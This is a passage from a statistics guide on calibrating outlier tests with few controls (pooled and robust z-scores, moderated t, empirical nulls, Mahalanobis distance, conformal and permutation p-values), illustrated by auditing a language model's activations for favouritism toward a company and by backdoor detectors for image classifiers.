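*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) credits this bound to Shiffler and shows where it comes from. Let $N - 1$ values equal $a$ and let the last equal $a + Ny$, with $y$ above zero. The mean is then $a + y$ and the standard deviation is $y\sqrt{N}$. The last value is $(N-1)y$ above the mean, so its z-score is $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$, which doesn't depend on $y$. Moving the outlier further away increases its distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

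A pooled z-score cannot exceed 2.85 with ten values or 3.02 with eleven, so a rule that flags pooled z-scores above 3 will never flag anything in a pool of ten or fewer. With 518 cases, as in the topic-group screen by Haselhorst and colleagues, the bound is 22.7 and pooling hardly matters.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found the bound in real data. They were looking for failing drives in usage figures for more than 45,000 groups of 14 disk drives. No z-score was above 3.474, which is the bound for a group of 14 ($13/\sqrt{14}$), though the team that supplied the data mistakenly attributed the limit to physical constraints.

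They also proved that the bound drops when several cases are anomalous at once. With $k$ outliers, where $k$ is less than half of $N$, it becomes

$$z_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{(N-1)(N-k)}{Nk}}$$

Two outliers in the same group make each other look more ordinary, an effect called *masking*. With two failing drives in a group of 14, neither can score above 2.36. If a model favours two of six companies equally, neither can score above 1.29.

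When a paper reports only a pooled z-score, a reader can still recover the correct statistic from it:

$$t = z_{\text{pooled}}\sqrt{\frac{N(N-2)}{(N-1)^2 - N z_{\text{pooled}}^2}}$$

For the candidate company, this converts 1.65 back to 2.74, with $N - 2 = 4$ degrees of freedom. The p-value is valid only if the researchers named the candidate beforehand. If they screened all six companies and picked the highest, they also need the adjustment in "Correcting for many layers and concepts".

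A control can mask the candidate even when the candidate is kept out of the pool. If one of five controls scores at least as high as the candidate, the candidate's z can't exceed $4/\sqrt{5} = 1.79$, by the same argument as before. So a z above 1.79 against five controls means that the candidate outscored all five.

### When the null is not a bell curve

Every p-value and error rate so far assumes that scores are normally distributed. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2006) simulated the effect of non-normal scores. Heavy tails alone, which make extreme scores more common in both directions, raised the t-test's false positive rate only modestly in small and moderate control groups. In larger groups, the rate fell below the intended one. Heavy tails combined with skew raised false positive rates much more in small groups, to as much as 14.31%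 for the z-score and 9.96% for the t-test when the intended rate was 5%.

Scores from an activation screen could plausibly be skewed. A few normal companies might score very high for harmless reasons, perhaps because their names overlap with words of praise. A similar problem is documented in backdoor detection. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) looks for backdoors in image classifiers by finding, for each pair of classes, the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mistake the first class for the second. A very small change suggests a planted trigger. But some pairs in clean classifiers also need only a small change, so a detector that relies on the size of the change alone is likely to make false detections.

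A simple null shows how badly this can distort the t-test. Suppose that the scores of 95% of normal companies follow a bell curve, while the other 5% all score higher by about the same large amount. If the auditor has five controls, there is a 77% chance ($0.95^5$) that none comes from the high group. The controls then look normal, and she will flag any candidate from the high group. If a control comes from the high group, it widens the spread so much that she flags no candidates.

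| Rate the auditor intends with the t-test | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 4.6% |
| 0.135% | 4.0% |

The error is tolerable at the 5% level, but at the strictest level the test flags about 29 times as many normal companies as intended, because a stricter threshold hardly reduces the number of flags from the high group. A small p-value from a few controls is therefore much less trustworthy than a moderate one. With the t-test and five controls, a p-value of 0.03 depends mainly on the middle of the null distribution, while a p-value of 0.001 depends almost entirely on the shape of its unobserved tail.

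Using thirty controls wouldn't fix the test itself. Under the same null, the three rates would be about 6%, 5% and 4%. But the auditor would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one company from the high group and could stop assuming a bell curve.

With only five controls, she can't check the shape of the null distribution. She would need 59 controls for a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 5% of the null, and about 2,200 for the same chance of including one from the top 0.135%. Normality tests can't help, because five scores from the main group will look normal whatever the other 5% of companies score.

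The choice of scale has a similar but milder effect. If the auditor takes logarithms of the six scores first, the z-score falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the corrected p-value rises from 0.026 to 0.042. The five controls fit a bell curve about equally well on either scale, so she has to choose one before scoring, based on earlier data or how the score works. "Rank and permutation tests" covers p-values that don't depend on the distribution's shape.

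### Robust z-scores

A robust z-score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD). To compute the MAD, the auditor takes each control's distance from the median, ignoring the sign, and finds the median of those distances. Iglewicz and Hoaglin define the modified z-score as

$$M = \frac{0.6745\,(x - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

where the constant 0.6745 makes the scaled MAD match the standard deviation in large normal samples. They suggest flagging values beyond 3.5 in either direction.

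The modified z-score works well when a pool contains several outliers. In one of their examples, eight of ten values lie between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. The two outliers mask each other by inflating the standard deviation, so their ordinary z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91, while their modified z-scores are about 26.

Among the five companies, the median is 0.9. The distances from it are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the MAD is 0.1 and the candidate's robust z-score is 4.7. Much of the increase over the ordinary z-score of 3.0 comes from how the MAD behaves in small samples rather than from stronger evidence.

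Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million normal samples of each size. On average, the scaled MAD was 33% too small with three values, 18% with five, 9% with ten and 3% with thirty. Correcting for this reduces the candidate's score from 4.7 to 3.9. The MAD also varied more between samples than the standard deviation did, with about 2.6 times the variance in samples of five after both were corrected for bias.

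With three controls, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores, so it can be tiny by chance. If the controls score 0.90, 0.91 and 1.30, a candidate at 1.00 gets a robust z-score of 6.1, although one of the controls scored higher. If control and candidate scores come from the same normal distribution, a threshold of 3 on the robust z-score, with three controls and no bias correction, has a false positive rate of 15%, compared with 6.1% for the ordinary z-score.

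Park and colleagues also tested the Shamos estimator, which takes the median of the differences between all pairs of values and multiplies it by about 1.05. They estimated a spread from ten groups of five values and corrected each method for bias.

| Method | Mean squared error, clean data | Mean squared error after adding 50 to one value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 47 |
| MAD | 0.31 | 0.37 |
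| Shamos | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With five controls, the Shamos estimator is a reasonable compromise. It can tolerate one extreme value, while the MAD can tolerate two. With three controls, the Shamos estimator can't tolerate any. For the five companies, it gives a spread of 0.19, close to the ordinary spread of 0.2.

Whether the auditor wants this protection depends on why a control might score high. Suppose the fifth company had scored 1.6 instead of 1.3, level with the candidate. The candidate's ordinary z-score would fall to 1.7, while the robust one would stay at 4.7. She can't determine from the five scores alone whether the fifth company is normal or the model favours it too. If the model favours both companies, the robust score is the better guide. But if the fifth company is normal, then one normal company in five has scored as high as the candidate, and the robust score leaves out the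 most relevant evidence she has.

Backdoor researchers have used robust z-scores with few comparison values. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes Neural Cleanse. For each label, this method looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier choose that label. It then measures how many scaled median absolute deviations (MADs) the smallest of these changes lies from their median, and treats a model with a result above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor.

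The probability that a flagged model is poisoned depends partly on how common poisoned models are, so the threshold alone can't determine it. If a clean model's label values follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre. But the detector picks the most extreme label, so each additional label gives it another chance to flag a clean model. With ten independent labels and a known spread, at least one label of a clean model will fall more than two standard deviations below the centre about 21% of the time. Estimating the spread from ten values adds further error.

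Xiang and colleagues address two of these weaknesses. They exclude the suspected class pairs when estimating the null, which avoids masking, and they adapt the threshold to the number of classes.

The standard 3.5 cutoff also needs adjusting in small samples. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, holding false flags at 5% required a cutoff of 4.19 with ten values, 3.78 with twenty and 3.60 with forty. Their simulations included the candidate in the pool, so an auditor who keeps it separate should simulate her own cutoff. With $n$ controls, she draws $n + 1$ values from a normal distribution, treats the first as the candidate, computes its robust z-score against the rest, and repeats this 100,000 times. The 95th percentile of the scores is the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test if the null is normal.

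## Pooling and shrinking variance estimates

Five controls give only a rough estimate of the spread, but an auditor who can't find more may have other scores she can use. She may have scored the same companies at other layers, run the same screen on banks and airlines, or screened hundreds of candidates at once. These scores help only if she is right about how their spread relates to the spread she is trying to estimate.

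### Pooling across screens

The simplest assumption is that the true spread is the same in every screen. The auditor can then average the variances, weighting each by its degrees of freedom, $d_g = n_g - 1$:

$$s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{\sum_g d_g s_g^2}{\sum_g d_g}$$

Suppose she has screened ten industries, with five control companies in each, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.2. This pooled estimate has 40 degrees of freedom instead of 4. The candidate's t-statistic stays at 2.74, because the mean still comes from the five companies in its own industry, but the p-value falls from 0.026 to 0.005.

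The pooled estimate is inaccurate when the spread differs between industries. If the true spread in the candidate's industry is 0.4 and the pooled estimate is 0.2, a test meant to flag 5% of normal companies will flag about 20% of them.

### The moderated t-statistic

Geneticists needed something between pooling everything and pooling nothing. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, but an experiment may include only a few samples, so some genes appear to have almost no variation purely by chance. In *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, Smyth (2004) pulled each gene's variance towards a typical value:

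$$\tilde s_g^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d_g s_g^2}{d_0 + d_g}$$

In a screen, $s_g^2$ is the control variance in one cell, meaning one combination of layer and question. The typical variance across cells is $s_0^2$, and $d_0$ is the number of degrees of freedom that the other cells are worth. For one candidate and $n$ controls, the *moderated t-statistic* is

$$\tilde t_g = \frac{x_g - \bar x_g}{\tilde s_g\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

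If the candidate is normal, this follows a t distribution with $d_0 + d_g$ degrees of freedom. Setting $d_0 = 0$ gives the ordinary t-test, and an infinite $d_0$ gives complete pooling. The result assumes that the true variances differ between cells, with $1/\sigma_g^2$ distributed as $\chi^2_{d_0}/(d_0 s_0^2)$.

Suppose the auditor has scored the six companies in 200 cells and found $s_0 = 0.2$ and $d_0 = 4$. One of these cells is the running example, and in another the controls happen to lie very close together.

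| | Running example | Tight cell |
|---|---|---|
| Control scores | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.95, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.05 |
| Candidate's score | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| z-score | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary t (one-sided p) | 2.74 (0.026) | 4.56 (0.005) |
| Moderated standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.146 |
| Moderated t (one-sided p) | 2.74 (0.013) | 1.57 (0.078) |

Moderation removes most of the tight cell's significance, although that cell looks like the stronger finding beforehand. Even if the true spread were 0.2 everywhere, about one cell in 140 would have a standard deviation of 0.05 or less by chance, so a search through 200 cells should find one or two. Moderation makes the running example slightly stronger, because the other cells support its estimate of the spread.

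One of Smyth's examples is an experiment on mutant zebrafish, with four arrays and 8,448 probes. The two probes for the mutated gene had ordinary t-statistics of 20 to 24, while a gene labelled fb26b10 had one of 39.1. The standard deviation for fb26b10 was about a quarter of the typical value. After moderation, its t-statistic fell to 12.4, and the two probes for the mutated gene moved to the top of the list.

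Smyth also simulated 15,000 genes, of which 300 had really changed, with four degrees of freedom for each gene. That is what five controls provide. The AUROC for picking out the changed genes was:

| True variances | No pooling | Complete pooling | Moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 0.748 | 0.688 | 0.753 |
| Somewhat different | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Nearly equal | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

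Moderation improved ranking only slightly, but it was never worse than either extreme. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, which favoured the method.

### How much the other cells are worth

The auditor estimates $d_0$ from how much $\log s_g^2$ varies between cells. With five controls, sampling error alone gives $\log s_g^2$ a variance of $\psi'(2) = 0.645$, where $\psi'$ is the trigamma function. If she observes a variance of 1.29, the other 0.645 reflects real differences between cells, and solving $\psi'(d_0/2) = 0.645$ gives $d_0 = 4$. If she observes 0.645 or less, she has no evidence that the true spreads differ, and Smyth's method sets $d_0$ to infinity.

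$d_0$ can be estimated well from thousands of genes, but not from twenty cells. If the true value is 4, an estimate from 20 independent cells that is off by one standard error could be as low as 3 or as high as 13. A few cells with very large spreads can also distort the estimate. *Package 'limma'*, the manual for the software that implements the method, lists a later robust version by Phipson and colleagues.

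Dependence between cells is a bigger problem for activation screening. Smyth assumes that the variances from different genes are independent, and concedes that this isn't realistic for microarrays either. An auditor who scores the same five control companies at 40 layers gets 40 variances from only five units. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so if the five companies are unusually alike at one layer, they probably are at the next.

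In the extreme case, every layer gives identical scores. The variances are then equal, so Smyth's method sets $d_0$ to infinity, and the candidate's p-value falls from 0.026 to 0.008 even though the extra layers add no information. Pooling over other industries avoids this problem because it brings in new companies. An auditor who pools over layers can guard against it by treating each block of similar layers as one cell. She first has to put the scores on a common scale, for example by dividing them by the typical length of activations at each layer, because raw variances may not be comparable across layers.

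### Efron's empirical null

When an auditor screens hundreds of candidates, she can estimate the null distribution from the candidates themselves, provided that nearly all of them are normal. Efron, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, calls this the *empirical null*. The usual theoretical null says that the z-values of normal cases have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efron instead fits a smooth curve $f(z)$ to the histogram of all the z-values and reads the centre and width from its main peak:

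$$\delta_0 = \arg\max_z f(z), \qquad \sigma_0 = \left[-\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\log f(z)\right]^{-1/2}_{z=\delta_0}$$

The second formula works because the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola whose second derivative is $-1/\sigma^2$. The auditor then replaces each $z$ with $(z - \delta_0)/\sigma_0$.

This can change the conclusions. One of Efron's datasets compares 3,226 genes in the tumours of 15 breast cancer patients, seven with one inherited mutation and eight with another. Under the theoretical null, 35 genes, all with z-values beyond 3.35, each had an estimated probability below 10% of being a false alarm. But the main peak of the z-values had a width of 1.58, so a z-value of 3.35 was about 2.1 widths from the centre, and under the empirical null no gene met the 10% threshold.

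Part of the explanation was that the samples weren't independent. In the group of eight, the first four microarrays correlated with each other, and so did the last four, which made the t-statistics spread more widely than theory predicted. Paraphrased prompts and related models can widen the spread in an activation screen in the same way. Efron lists two other causes of a wide peak: unmeasured differences between the groups and large numbers of real but uninteresting effects. A screen that compares companies will usually have both.

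If all the candidates share the same five controls and the auditor uses ordinary z-scores, every z-score subtracts the same mean and divides by the same standard deviation. Re-centring and rescaling the z-scores across the candidates cancels both, so the final scores don't depend on what the controls scored. The other candidates are now serving as the controls, and the auditor has to be willing to defend that choice.

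The method needs a large pool. Efron suggests more than 100 cases, and even with the 444 z-values in another dataset, from a study of HIV drugs, the estimated width of 1.20 had a standard error of 0.08. Six companies are too few to form a peak, but the 518 topic groups that Haselhorst and colleagues screened would probably be enough.

Fitting the null also requires anomalies to be rare. Efron sets the limit at 10%, where anomalies can widen the fitted null by at most 4% and shift its centre by at most 0.07. At 30%, they can widen it by up to 22% and shift its centre by up to 0.27. Cruder estimates are more sensitive to real effects in the tails. For the HIV data, these effects cause half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles to give a width of 1.47 instead of 1.20. And if a model favours most of the companies in the pool, the peak consists of favoured companies and the neutral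 ones look anomalous.

Dependence between the screened scores can make the peak too narrow. Suppose an auditor screens 500 prompts written from one template, and the template gives their scores a correlation of 0.5. The scores shift together, so the peak is about 71% as wide as the full null distribution, and its centre is off by a random amount. The empirical null is still well calibrated for normal prompts from the same template, because they share the shift, but a normal prompt written another way has about a 4% chance of a rescaled score above 3, roughly 31 times the nominal rate.

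Finally, Efron assumes that the peak is Gaussian and does not examine skewed nulls. If 5% of normal companies score high for harmless reasons, the fitted null will not cover them, so the screen will flag them. With hundreds of candidates, though, the auditor can at least see that group in the histogram and investigate it.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Each candidate has had a single score so far. A detector can instead compare whole activations, as Johnston and colleagues did with the Mahalanobis distance. For a candidate activation $x$ with $k$ dimensions, and controls with mean $\bar x$ and sample covariance matrix $S$, the squared distance is

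$$D^2 = (x - \bar x)^\top S^{-1} (x - \bar x)$$

In one dimension this is the squared z-score. In more dimensions, $S^{-1}$ shrinks deviations in directions where the controls vary a lot, magnifies them where the controls vary little, and allows for correlations. *Critical comparison of methods for fault diagnosis in metabolomics data* notes that one number doesn't show which variables are abnormal.

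The formula requires more controls than dimensions. $S$ is built from the $n$ deviations $x_i - \bar x$, which add up to zero. Any one of them therefore follows from the rest, so they span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. In every direction orthogonal to that span, the controls have zero variance, and inverting $S$ would mean dividing by zero. Five controls in a 5,120-dimensional activation space leave at least 5,116 such directions. *High dimensionality* (2019) warns that applying many traditional methods directly to data like this is nonsense.

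One workaround is to keep only the directions in which the controls vary, as Johnston and colleagues did for some scores. If the auditor keeps all $n - 1$ of them, every control has the same squared distance, $(n-1)^2/n$, whatever the data, so the distances can't be used to estimate how much normal cases differ. The projection also discards any part of the candidate outside the controls' span. With five controls, it would keep less than 0.1% of the squared length of a deviation in a random direction.

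### How far away a normal point lands

Even when $S$ is invertible, distances from few controls are much larger than textbook thresholds allow for. If the auditor knew the true mean and covariance, the squared distance of a normal case would follow a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, averaging $k$. With estimates from $n$ controls, and normally distributed activations, a new normal case instead follows

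$$D^2 \sim \frac{k(n^2-1)}{n(n-k)}\,F_{k,\,n-k}$$

where $F_{k,n-k}$ is the F distribution with $k$ and $n-k$ degrees of freedom. Elfadaly, Garthwaite and Crawford (2016), in *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index*, use this law to compare one patient's results on several tests with those of a control group. With $k = 1$ it reduces to the square of the t-test for one new case. Its mean is

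$$E[D^2] = k \cdot \frac{n+1}{n} \cdot \frac{n-1}{n-k-2}$$

With 10 dimensions and 20 controls, this is $10 \times 1.05 \times 2.375 = 24.9$. The factor of 1.05 comes from estimating the mean, and 2.375 comes from estimating the covariance. With so few controls, $S$ greatly underestimates the variance along some directions, and its inverse magnifies any deviation along them.

The usual 5% cutoff from the chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom is 18.3, well below the average normal case.

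| Controls (10 dimensions) | Average $D^2$ of a new normal case | Normal cases above 18.3 | Correct 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | infinite | 92% | 1,156 |
| 20 | 24.9 | 55% | 59.4 |
| 30 | 16.6 | 34% | 35.2 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 19% | 25.9 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 11% | 21.5 |

A hundred controls are still too few for the chi-squared cutoff. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009), in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, found chi-squared limits systematically too low with 100 observations in six dimensions. Robust covariance estimates, used to keep outliers from masking one another, don't solve the problem. In one of the paper's comparisons, a test designed to raise a false alarm in 1% of clean samples did so in 88.6%.

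The F distribution gives the right false positive rate, but Elfadaly and colleagues found that its p-value is a biased estimate of the share of the normal population that lies further out than the candidate. They found that the chi-squared p-value is also biased.

### Why the fitting points look too close

The auditor might hope to see what is normal by computing the distances of the controls themselves. Those are too small. Each control pulled the mean towards itself and stretched $S$ in its own direction, so, as Hardin and Rocke (1999), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, explain, the estimates accommodate the random fluctuations in the data. For a control that took part in the fitting, the distribution is

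$$D_i^2 \sim \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}\,\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{k}{2}, \frac{n-k-1}{2}\right)$$

*Calculating the Chart Statistic* credits this result to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring, who built on work by Wilks. A beta variable can't exceed 1, so no fitting point's squared distance can exceed $(n-1)^2/n$, the square of the bound on pooled z-scores.

With 20 controls in 10 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distances of the controls used for fitting average 9.5 and can't exceed 18.05. The chi-squared cutoff of 18.3 would therefore never flag one of these controls, but it would flag 55% of new normal cases. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitted controls' distribution, 14.0, is worse because it would flag 71% of new normal cases.

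Factories that monitor several measurements at once use two limits. *Multivariate Control Charts* gives a beta limit for the observations used to set up the chart and an F limit for later ones. An auditor needs the F limit if she kept the candidate out of the fitting, and a beta-type limit if she included it. *Appropriate Critical Values When Testing for a Single Multivariate Outlier* (Penny, 1996) showed that cutoffs others had recommended for the second case were wrong.

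### Shrinkage, fewer dimensions or held-out controls

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage makes the covariance matrix invertible by mixing it with a much simpler one:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)S + \alpha\,\bar v I$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average variance across dimensions and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method sets $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate. As in the moderated t-statistic, this raises implausibly small variances towards a typical value, so a dimension that varies little by chance can no longer produce an enormous distance.

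Shrinkage assumes that the typical variance $\bar v$ is about right for every direction. The dominant activation dimensions described in "Choosing the controls" badly violate this assumption. In that section's 1,000-dimensional example, the one large dimension raises $\bar v$ to 11, although the other 999 each have a variance of 1. Even with $\alpha = 0.1$, shrinkage doubles the variance estimates for those 999 dimensions and halves an anomaly's squared distance in them. Standardising each dimension first, using separate data, avoids this problem.

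Shrinkage also means the scores no longer follow the F distribution, so the auditor has to find her threshold some other way. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) used Ledoit–Wolf with 96 measurements and only 302 normal samples. The target false alarm rate was 1%, and the measured rate on a random split of the normal samples was 0.98%. With so few samples, that is at most two false alarms, so the true rate could well be two or three times as high.

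Reducing the number of dimensions keeps the F distribution usable, provided that the auditor chooses the directions without looking at the controls or the candidate. For example, she might name two or three concept directions in advance. With five controls, the correct 5% cutoff for $D^2$ is 9.3 in one dimension, 31 in two, 138 in three and about 4,300 in four, so she can rarely use more than two.

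Principal components are a common alternative, but choosing them from the same few controls means the test statistic no longer follows an F distribution, because this selects the directions in which those controls happened to vary most. An anomaly may also lie in the discarded directions. When EleutherAI tested detectors on models with Alice and Bob prompts, the full Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.796 for a version that used only the top principal components.

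Calibrating on held-out controls requires the fewest assumptions. The auditor estimates the mean and covariance from some of the controls, computes the distances of the rest, and ranks the candidate's distance among them, as "Rank and permutation tests" explains. This works with any distance, with or without shrinkage, and doesn't require normally distributed activations. But a 5% test needs at least 19 held-out controls, so an auditor with 20 would have only one left to estimate a covariance matrix from. If the controls are trusted prompts, there may be hundreds of them, and she can combine shrinkage with a held-out set. If they are companies or models, she will usually do better with one or two directions chosen in advance and the F cutoff.

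## Rank and permutation tests

The t-test and the F cutoff assume that normal scores follow a bell curve, which an auditor can't check with five controls. A rank test uses only the order of the scores, so its p-value is valid as long as the scores are exchangeable.

### Why the rank p-value is valid

With $s_0$ for the candidate's score and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the controls' scores, the rank p-value is

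$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \ge 1 : s_i \ge s_0\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are no ties. Exactly $k$ of the $n+1$ cases are then in the top $k$. If the candidate is normal, exchangeability gives every case the same chance of being one of them, so the candidate's chance is $k/(n+1)$. The candidate is in the top $k$ exactly when $p \le k/(n+1)$. Therefore

$$P\left(p \le \frac{k}{n+1}\right) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

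which is what a valid p-value requires. Ties only make the test more cautious, because the formula counts a tied control against the candidate.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the null distribution. Even if some normal companies score high for harmless reasons, as in the example where the t-test failed, a rank test with 19 controls and a 5% threshold flags at most 5% of normal companies.

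In exchange, the p-value can't fall below $1/(n+1)$.

| Controls | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 19 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.032 |
| 99 | 0.010 |
| 740 | 0.00135 |

A rank test with five controls can't give a p-value below 1/6. The candidate company gets 0.167 whether it scores 1.4 or 140. With 18 or fewer controls, the test never flags anything at the 5% level. If the auditor would also have reported an unusually low score, she has to double the p-value and needs at least 39 controls to reach 0.05.

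The t-test gives 0.026 on the same six scores, so the difference from 0.167 is due entirely to the assumption of normality. An auditor with five controls should report both p-values and name that assumption.

Some software produces p-values below the floor by fitting a smooth curve to the control scores and taking the p-values from its tail. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, include this option in their package but warn that it has no guarantee in finite samples. With five controls, the p-value depends mostly on the amount of smoothing. If the auditor places a small bell curve on each of the five company scores and sets their width by a common rule of thumb, the candidate's p-value is about 0.005. Halving the width lowers it to about 0.00001.

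### Conformal p-values

*Conformal inference* is a family of methods that derive error guarantees from exchangeability. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) apply it to detectors that learn what normal data look like. They train the detector on some of the normal cases and use the rest, the *calibration set*, as controls. The p-value is the rank p-value above, so it is valid even if the detector is poor, though a poor detector will miss most anomalies.

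The controls used to fit a detector have to be separate from those used to rank new cases, because a detector gives its own training cases anomaly scores that are too low. If the auditor fitted a Mahalanobis distance to 20 controls in 10 dimensions and then ranked new cases against the same 20, more than half of all normal candidates would score higher than every control and receive a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

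The detector also has to stay fixed while it scores the controls and the candidate. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a Python library for anomaly detection, don't meet this condition.

In the company example, the direction for favourable judgement comes from other texts, so all five companies can serve as calibration controls. If the auditor had instead built the direction by contrasting the candidate's prompts with the controls' prompts, the candidate would have scored highest by construction.

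### What "valid on average" leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over all the control sets the auditor might have drawn. Bates and colleagues call this *marginal* validity. Once she has drawn a set, the false positive rate for future candidates is fixed, and it may be well above or below the target.

If scores are continuous and independent, that rate follows a known distribution. For a threshold $\alpha$,

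$$\text{false positive rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

| Controls | Threshold | Average false positive rate | Rate that one control set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/6 | 16.7% | 37% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 5% | 11% |
| 99 | 0.05 | 5% | 7.9% |

The average false alarm rate is the relevant figure for a single audit with its own controls. It is less reassuring for a company that collects 19 trusted prompts once and then screens every incoming prompt against them. If those 19 happen to score low, the company will get too many false alarms every day, and the procedure will not correct the problem.

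Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for most individual control sets, such as 90%. When there are few controls, the adjustment makes small p-values much larger. With their recommended settings, the smallest adjusted p-value from 20 controls is 0.21, and it takes about 90 controls to reach 0.05.

### Using every control twice

Splitting 20 controls into ten for training and ten for calibration gives a poorly fitted detector and a minimum p-value of 1/11. The result also depends on which controls go in which half, so an auditor who tries several splits and reports the best one is more likely to report a false positive.

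Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, avoid the split by *cross-fitting*, which means fitting the detector several times and leaving out different controls each time. In the leave-one-out version, the auditor takes each control $i$ in turn, fits a detector $s_{-i}$ to the other $n-1$ controls, and uses it to score both control $i$ and the candidate:

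$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_{-i}(x_i) \ge s_{-i}(x_0)\}}{n+1}$$

All 20 controls now count toward the p-value, so the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/21. But each comparison uses a different detector, so the proof for rank p-values no longer applies. Hennhöfer and Preisach call the results heuristic approximations.

Prediction intervals built in the same way have a weaker guarantee. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), their error rate is usually close to the target but is only guaranteed to stay below twice the target. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) explains that a related method has the same factor of two because it in effect averages p-values, and an average of valid p-values is valid only up to a factor of two.

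The factor of two disappears with fewer than 39 controls and a 5% threshold. For each pair of the $n+1$ cases (the candidate and the $n$ controls), a detector fitted to the other $n-1$ cases determines which scores higher. At most one case can outscore all the others. If the candidate is normal, every case is equally likely to do so, so the candidate outscores every control with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. With 19 to 38 controls, a 5% test flags the candidate only if it outscores every control.

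The argument requires a fitting method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the cases, and the same detector must score both sides of each comparison. The argument doesn't apply to a variant that takes less compute and scores the candidate with a detector fitted to all $n$ controls.

Another approach is to fit one detector to the controls and the candidate together, without labels, and then rank the candidate's score among the controls' scores. Every case is used in the fit in the same way, so the rank p-value is exactly valid. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) extends this idea to many candidates at once while limiting the expected share of false positives among those flagged. On synthetic data and on a set of ordinary and malicious prompts, its method detected more anomalies than methods that split the data, even with few reference cases.

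The drawback is masking: the candidate now influences the fit, which can hide how unusual it is. In the extreme case, the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are controls, and the auditor computes the Mahalanobis distance in all the directions in which the pooled cases vary. Every case then gets the same distance, and the p-value is 1.

### The permutation test step by step

Permutation tests extend the same reasoning to comparisons between groups. Suppose the auditor has five models from a suspect developer and five clean ones, and wants to know whether a linear direction separates their activations better than chance. The test takes six steps:

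1. She lists every part of the analysis that uses the labels "suspect" and "clean". This usually includes fitting the direction and may include choosing the layer or the strength of regularisation.
2. She runs the analysis with the real labels and records the statistic, such as the accuracy on held-out models.
3. She shuffles the labels among the models, leaving the activations as they are.
4. She repeats everything on the list with the shuffled labels and records the new statistic.
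5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 until she has $m$ shuffled results, and counts the number $b$ that are at least as large as the real one.
6. She reports $p = (b+1)/(m+1)$.

Step 4 matters most because ten activations in a 5,120-dimensional space can almost always be separated perfectly, however she labels them. If she fitted the direction once with the real labels and shuffled only afterwards, the real labels would fit that direction better than any others, and she would get the smallest possible p-value even if the models didn't differ. If she also picked the best of many layers, she has to repeat that choice for each shuffle (see "Correcting for many layers and concepts").

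The "+1" in step 6 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show what happens without it. If the null is true and the statistic is continuous, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$. The false positive rate of the uncorrected estimate $b/m$ is therefore

$$P\left(\frac{b}{m} \le \alpha\right) = \frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m+1}$$

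With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, the actual false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The error is worse in large searches. In one published example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has any real effect. About 30 genes still get an uncorrected p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple tests.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the assumptions and proofs for the corrected formula. The reasoning is the same as in the proof for controls. If the labels are interchangeable under the null, the real labelling is no more likely than any other to give the highest statistic.

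### How many relabellings there are

Small groups allow few distinct relabellings, which limits the p-value in the same way as having few controls.

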